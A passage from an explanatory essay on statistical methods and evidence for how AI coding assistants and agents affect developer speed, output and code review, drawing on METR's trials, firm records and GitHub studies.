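Cognitive load ~ GenAI use + task category + task duration + (1 | participant)

In this notation, the 1 in the brackets is a random intercept for each participant. The regression allows for people who rate everything as demanding but assumes that AI changes the load equally for all 21 of them. Nobody else did the same tasks, so it couldn't have a term for each task. The one-point difference between tasks with and without AI is thus probably less certain than its p-value implies. White and colleagues used intercepts for students and for pieces of code in their vibration test, which likewise assumes that the chatbot slowed everyone's reactions to the same degree. The fuller version for a coding trial would be

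log(time) ~ AI + session + (1 + AI | developer) + (1 + AI | task)

### METR's regression

Becker and colleagues analysed METR's first trial with a simpler regression:

log(time) = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast) + ε

The developer's forecast of how long an issue would take without AI is a proxy for difficulty, and including it removes much of the noise. It also corrects for the AI-allowed issues being slightly harder by chance, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Developers made the forecasts before issues were randomly assigned, so using them can't bias the result. The 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

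Becker and colleagues left out a term for the developer because the developer's identity explained little once the forecast was in the regression, and versions that included it gave similar slowdowns. Whether the analysis needs a term that lets AI's effect vary between developers depends on the question. For the average effect on these 16 people's issues, the only randomness comes from the random assignment, and the interval of a 2% to 39% slowdown is fair. For the average effect on developers like them, the 16 are a sample, and differences in how AI affects them add uncertainty. If AI's effect varied as much as in the worked crossover example, the interval would widen to roughly 2% less time to 45% more.

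METR's checks suggest less variation than that. Standard errors that account for correlation among each developer's issues gave a similar confidence interval, and resampling the developers gave a somewhat wider one. Sixteen developers are too few to measure the variation well, but 75% of them were slower with AI, so the direction of the result for this group is more certain than its size.

To compare kinds of issue, Becker and colleagues added a term that is 1 only if AI was allowed and the issue belonged to a given group. One comparison grouped issues by how much time developers had predicted AI would save. Developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but the slowdown shrank steadily as the predicted saving rose, and AI didn't slow them down on the issues where they had predicted the largest savings. This supports the argument that the tasks developers later kept out of METR's second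 trial were ones where AI helps more.

### The second trial, reanalysed

METR (2026) released the data from its second trial, and an outside analyst has since fitted a mixed-effects model to them. The model included the forecast as a covariate and, for each developer, a random intercept and a random slope for AI. The average estimated speed-up was 7%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%. A separate regression gave a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

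A mixed model pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when she has done few tasks. The share of her own deviation that it keeps is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect across developers and s the standard error of her own result. In the worked crossover, a developer with two tasks in each condition has an s of about 0.5, so the share is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25), or 20%. Suppose her raw times are 82% longer with AI, a coefficient of 0.60. The mixed model would put her at −0.22 + 0.2 × 0.82 = −0.06, a saving of about 5%, because most of such a large deviation is probably luck. The 25% in the reanalysis has already gone through this shrinking, so it is more believable than the same figure from one developer's raw times would be.

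The difference between 12% and 5% is weaker evidence. The analyst tried other ways of splitting the tasks first, chose a cut-off that made the gap larger, and gave no confidence intervals. Regression also cannot recover data on tasks that developers never submitted. The analyst's deliberately generous guess is a 20% speed-up, which assumes that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones that gained most.

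### Bayesian estimation

Twelve tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks. Standard software can estimate this variation as exactly zero, which gives the same analysis as ignoring it, or fail to reach a stable answer. A Bayesian version starts with a prior for each standard deviation, for example that values near 0.3 are plausible and values above 1 are not. It then averages over all the values that fit the data, so the interval for the average effect reflects uncertainty about the variation. Matuschek and colleagues note that maximal regressions usually converge when fitted this way, though they leave open whether it makes sense to fit such complicated models.

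With a neutral prior on b, the worked crossover gives a 94% probability that AI saves time on average and a 79% probability that it saves at least 10%, which a manager may find more helpful than "not significant". For complementarity, the software can compare the team with the better of the developer and the agent in each of its thousands of simulated answers, so the result includes the uncertainty about which of them is better alone.

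The prior's effect on the results depends on the data. Riedl and Weidmann tried six priors in the main regression for their 667 people, and the standard deviation of the gain from AI stayed between 1.45 and 1.57. In a small sample, the choice of prior can determine the result, as in the hand-over experiment by Borg and colleagues, so researchers should report results under several priors.

### Several outcomes

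A coding trial might measure time, tests passed, warnings, mental load and confidence. If AI affected none of them, and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%. It orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, the first two are below their limits (0.010 and 0.0125) but the third is above its limit (0.017), so the trial has two significant results instead of four.

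Naming one main outcome before the study is simpler, but measuring speed alone is not enough. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI. If so, their completion times with and without AI are not directly comparable.

To claim that AI saves time without harming quality, researchers have to show that quality didn't fall by more than some small margin. A non-significant difference doesn't show this. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions pass without AI and 78 of 100 pass with it. The difference isn't significant, but its confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 9 points better with AI. If there is no true difference, ruling out a fall of more than five points would take about 1,000 solutions per condition. Very few trials in this field are large enough to support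 the common statement that AI made developers faster "with no loss of quality".

### Writing the analysis down first

Every choice in this section can change a study's result, and researchers who make these choices after seeing the data can unintentionally favour the more interesting result. Preregistration, which Borg and colleagues used for their hand-over experiment, means publishing the plan beforehand. For a coding trial, the plan would name the main outcome, the rule for unfinished tasks, the full regression, and the margin for quality. It should also give the standard deviations assumed when choosing the number of developers and tasks.

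The plan has to cover what happens if the regression doesn't converge. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of how infants learn rules that ran in many laboratories, listed in advance the order in which random effects would be removed, starting with slopes for less central effects and ending with the intercept for each infant. A coding trial could similarly drop the correlations between random effects first and keep the random slope for AI as long as possible. If that slope also has to be dropped, the paper should state that its interval for the AI effect is probably too narrow.

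Researchers sometimes have to change their plans. METR started its first trial by randomising issues in blocks, but switched to coin flips after 25 issues because developers' lists were too short for blocks. Becker and colleagues reported the change and showed that leaving those issues out gave a slowdown of 20% instead of 19%. Outsiders can make such checks only if they have the data. Of the 48 papers that Frattini and colleagues reviewed, the data had never been available for 20 and the analysis scripts had never been shared for 30. METR published the data from both of its trials, which allowed someone outside the organisation to fit a different regression to the second.

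## Evidence from company records and public repositories

METR's two trials covered 63 developers in total. Company systems record far more work than any trial, though companies rarely publish the data. Code-hosting platforms log every commit and pull request, issue trackers such as Jira log when a team closes a task, and licence records show when a company introduced an AI tool. Open-source projects in public repositories provide similar logs that anyone can read.

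Company records and public repositories show what happens after code is written, which most trials leave out. If AI halves the time one developer at the shop needs to fix a bug, a trial can measure that saving. If it does the same for all 16 developers, the same colleagues have twice as many pull requests to review, and customers may wait as long as before for a fix. Records also cover coordination between teams, finished products, and people who would refuse to join a trial that took their AI away.

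Company records and public repositories lack random assignment, so the companies that buy an AI tool may have been growing faster already, or may have reorganised their teams in the month they bought it. They also lack hidden tests for checking the code, because everyone works on something different.

### Counts that grow without more getting done

Splitting a fix to a discount calculation into two pull requests doubles a developer's output when output is counted in pull requests. AI can also inflate counts of lines and commits. An agent might write 60 new lines and make five commits for a fix that takes a developer 12 lines and one commit, but the customer is charged the same price either way. Counts of finished issues and released products are harder to inflate, though a team can still split issues or release an app that nobody uses.

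The risk is greatest when a company makes the count a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on AI spending. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

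They don't seem to have raised their pull request counts by splitting their work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. This makes deliberate gaming unlikely, but it doesn't rule out inflation like that in the discount example, since AI can make a pull request longer without making it do more. Some of the extra bug fixes may also have repaired bugs that AI introduced.

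### Where the extra code goes

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked work beyond the pull request stage. They used records of 718 firms from Jellyfish, a company that sells analysis of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

| Change after adoption | AI assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
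| Lines added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished issues and projects | small, not significant | small, not significant |

For agents, the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. A gain of 5% or 10% is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the gain in code. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become bigger, by predicting how long each would take an engineer, and found no change in the average prediction. I think the tracker could still miss some real gains, because a team that plans 20 issues a fortnight will tend to close about 20, and extra work like the sales dashboard may never get an issue.

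Firms could also have used the benefit to do the same work with fewer people. Total employment did not fall by more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revisions, and reviewers wrote more comments. In their model, AI changes both the amount of code and its quality, which together can create a review queue. A simplified version for the shop shows how this can cancel a gain in the number of pull requests written. Reviewers have 20 hours a week and need 30 minutes per pull request, so they can review 40. Developers write 36, and all are reviewed. With agents, developers write 44, or 22% more, but each takes 33 minutes to review. Reviewers can then handle only 36 in their 20 hours, so the shop finishes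 as many as before.

About four more hours of reviewing a week would clear all 44, so moving that time from writing to reviewing would remove the bottleneck in this example. That may be hard if few people know the code well enough to review it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They distinguished among autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and return a pull request. Developers who adopt autonomous agents also use interactive ones more, so the researchers credited commits inside agent-written pull requests to the autonomous agent and all other extra commits to the interactive one.

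| Change 21–30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, come from adding up the rows of its table. The autocomplete figures are for people who adopted it in 2022 and the others are for people who adopted agents in 2025, so adding them assumes that the gains from each tool add to the gains from the others.

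The percentages are also averages across people. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total output rises by only 11%. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62%, compared with the average of 109%. The release figure covers far fewer people than the others because it excludes anyone who released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which leaves only 2,800 of 17,346 Claude Code adopters. Claude Code accounts for most of the gain in releases (29%), while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero.

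To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If G is the factor by which output grows at one stage, the next stage grows by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

when human effort stays the same. Autocomplete multiplied lines by 3.28, so files should grow by a factor of 1.54, close to the measured 1.51. Applying the formula four more times gives 9% more releases, against a measured 10%. An unlimited supply of code would raise files by 59% and releases by, again, about 9%. On this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the releases that faster typing alone could bring.

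The ceiling is probably too low in practice, because developers who save time writing code can spend it on later stages, which the formula doesn't account for. Interactive agents also exceed its predictions for files, commits and pull requests, and autonomous agents exceed its prediction for pull requests, presumably because the agents help with those stages directly.

People don't necessarily use more software when more is produced. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before.

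### What happens to review

At the company with the doubling target, pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by giving review work to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
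| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Careful review became rarer and slower. Among merged pull requests with human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at its peak and about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again in 2026 mainly because fewer changes went through careful review. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

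In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan's difference-in-differences analysis attributed the changes to wider trends. Without the control group, the changes could have been mistaken for evidence that agents make reviewers careless.

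The only large change specific to repositories with agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing improved a little, and developers' coding effort stayed the same. Agents may have written the longer descriptions, so they don't necessarily show that developers were more careful.

Developers in Awan's control group, the repositories without visible agents, can still use AI privately, and AI review tools may have spread to both groups at once. Comparing the groups can't reveal an effect that AI had on both. The study therefore rules out agents in a repository as the main cause of thinner reviews there, but not AI in general. The mandate study has no second company for comparison, so some of the decline it found in human comments might have happened without the mandate.

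Code reviews became slower in Chen and Stratton's company data but faster in Awan's public repositories. Perhaps companies more often require approval before merging, so extra changes pile up, while volunteers can merge them with little or no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that, among public projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes and 25% of their bug fixes went in without review, against 8% to 14% of people's changes. That gap has been narrowing.

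### Did AI cause the rise?

At the company with the target, early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI. Comparing them with non-users would count this existing difference as an effect of the tool, so He, Agarwal and colleagues compared each developer with herself in earlier months. They used the developers who never adopted AI only to estimate what would have happened without AI.

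*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies Microsoft's early 2026 rollout of Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers instruct by typing in a text window. Engineers who already merged a lot of code were more likely to try Copilot CLI, but the strongest predictor was colleagues' use. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager used it.

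Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January with a sample who never did. They used 15 months of data to model how the two groups' daily output moved together, then predicted what the adopters' output would have been without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain lasted through April. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, and the estimated effect was −1.1%, close to the expected zero.

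That check makes a long-standing difference between the groups an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out something that began in January, such as adopters' teams starting a big product push. The 24% is also the gain over older AI tools, because Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so it is weak evidence about how AI tools compare with coding without AI.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days, than in weeks when they didn't use them. This is weaker evidence, because an engineer will both use an agent more and merge more in a week spent coding than in a week spent in meetings.

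The effects of changes that reach everyone at once are even harder to separate from those of AI. At the company with the target, the estimated jump in a developer's output after adopting AI depends on how the researchers account for such changes.

| Comparison | Rise in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| Developer's earlier months, with one adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| The same, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 22% |
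| Only colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, first method | 18% (not significant) |
| Only colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, second method | 14% (not significant) |

Output rose for nearly all developers in early 2026, and the stricter methods treat that rise as a general time trend rather than an effect of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, and they have a point, since 36 of the 113 developers classed as non-adopters had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-written. In their preferred estimate, output rises 12% at adoption, and the gain grows to about 46% as a developer uses AI more. The estimate of that growth is unreliable, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster. It seems clear to me that AI raised output, but the paper's suggestion that it did so by a factor of at least about 1.5 is too confident.

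To check for coincidental bursts of activity, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to tools without AI. Developers who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, made 23% more commits 21 to 30 weeks later. That is far below the 109% for interactive agents but close enough to the 36% for autocomplete to cast some doubt on that estimate. The researchers consider the autocomplete figure consistent with the field trials by Cui and colleagues, but those trials counted pull requests, which rose by an estimated 26% in the trials and 11% in the GitHub data.

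A better solution is to find firms whose adoption date depended on something unrelated to their growth. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the dates when firms' GitHub contracts came up for review. Firms had set these dates before Copilot existed, and some adopted it sooner because their reviews came earlier. The paper applies this method to hiring, but the same dates could test the effect on review queues and finished work. The method would fail if contract reviews prompted firms to buy other useful products at the same time.

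Outsiders also have to trust the companies that supply the data. Jellyfish checked Chen and Stratton's manuscript only for confidential information, but it sells tools for diagnosing slow engineering teams and promoted an early version of the study with the question "So Where's the Business Impact?" Its customers aren't a random sample of firms. In an earlier analysis on the company's site, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for Copilot or Cursor, which misses developers who were already using AI on private accounts.

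Microsoft has a more direct interest. It supplied the confidential Copilot data for the GitHub study and employs all three researchers behind the rollout study, which found a 25% gain for Microsoft's own agent and 11% for Anthropic's. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose this and suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different work. Microsoft's data don't always favor its own products, since the GitHub study found that commits rose 199% with Claude Code and 43% with GitHub's interactive agent. Developers chose their own agents, so neither comparison shows which is better.

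### Keeping a human reviewer

Chen and Stratton's results support adding review capacity rather than removing reviewers. Reviewers asked for revisions more often after the firms started using agents, so without review the firms would have shipped code that a reviewer thought needed fixing. Determining how much of that code was faulty, and how much only conflicted with a reviewer's preferences, would require tracking defects after release.

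The GitHub study can't settle whether people are necessary, because its model assumes it. Usable AI output at a stage is

min(amount the AI produces, φ × hours of human review)

where φ is the amount a person can review in an hour. Without review, usable output is zero by definition. The formula is more helpful for deciding where to improve. If review is the limit, doubling the agent's output gains nothing, while doubling φ, perhaps through clearer changes or better tests, doubles usable output. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer says AI can take over steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Some of review fits that description, such as checking that tests exist. Knowing that the shop's discount must also work with gift cards doesn't.

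Microsoft's rollout data cover merged pull requests, but not how reviewers handled them or how many defects got through. The data imply only that a company that keeps reviewing every change will have to review roughly a quarter more changes from the same adopters.

The company with the doubling target is the closest thing to a test of less human review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was not noticeably more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But people undo a faulty change only if they notice the fault, and the researchers had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to change. Most changes also had an AI reviewer, so these results don't support merging changes with no review.

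Awan found that reviews also became thinner without visible agents, so a project that bans agents shouldn't expect the ban alone to restore careful review.

A company could learn more by randomly assigning low-risk pull requests, such as new tests or documentation, to review by a person or by AI alone. Researchers would compare defects, time spent on later repairs and developers' knowledge of the code over the following year. The experiment could exclude payment code, with a person still reviewing every change to it.
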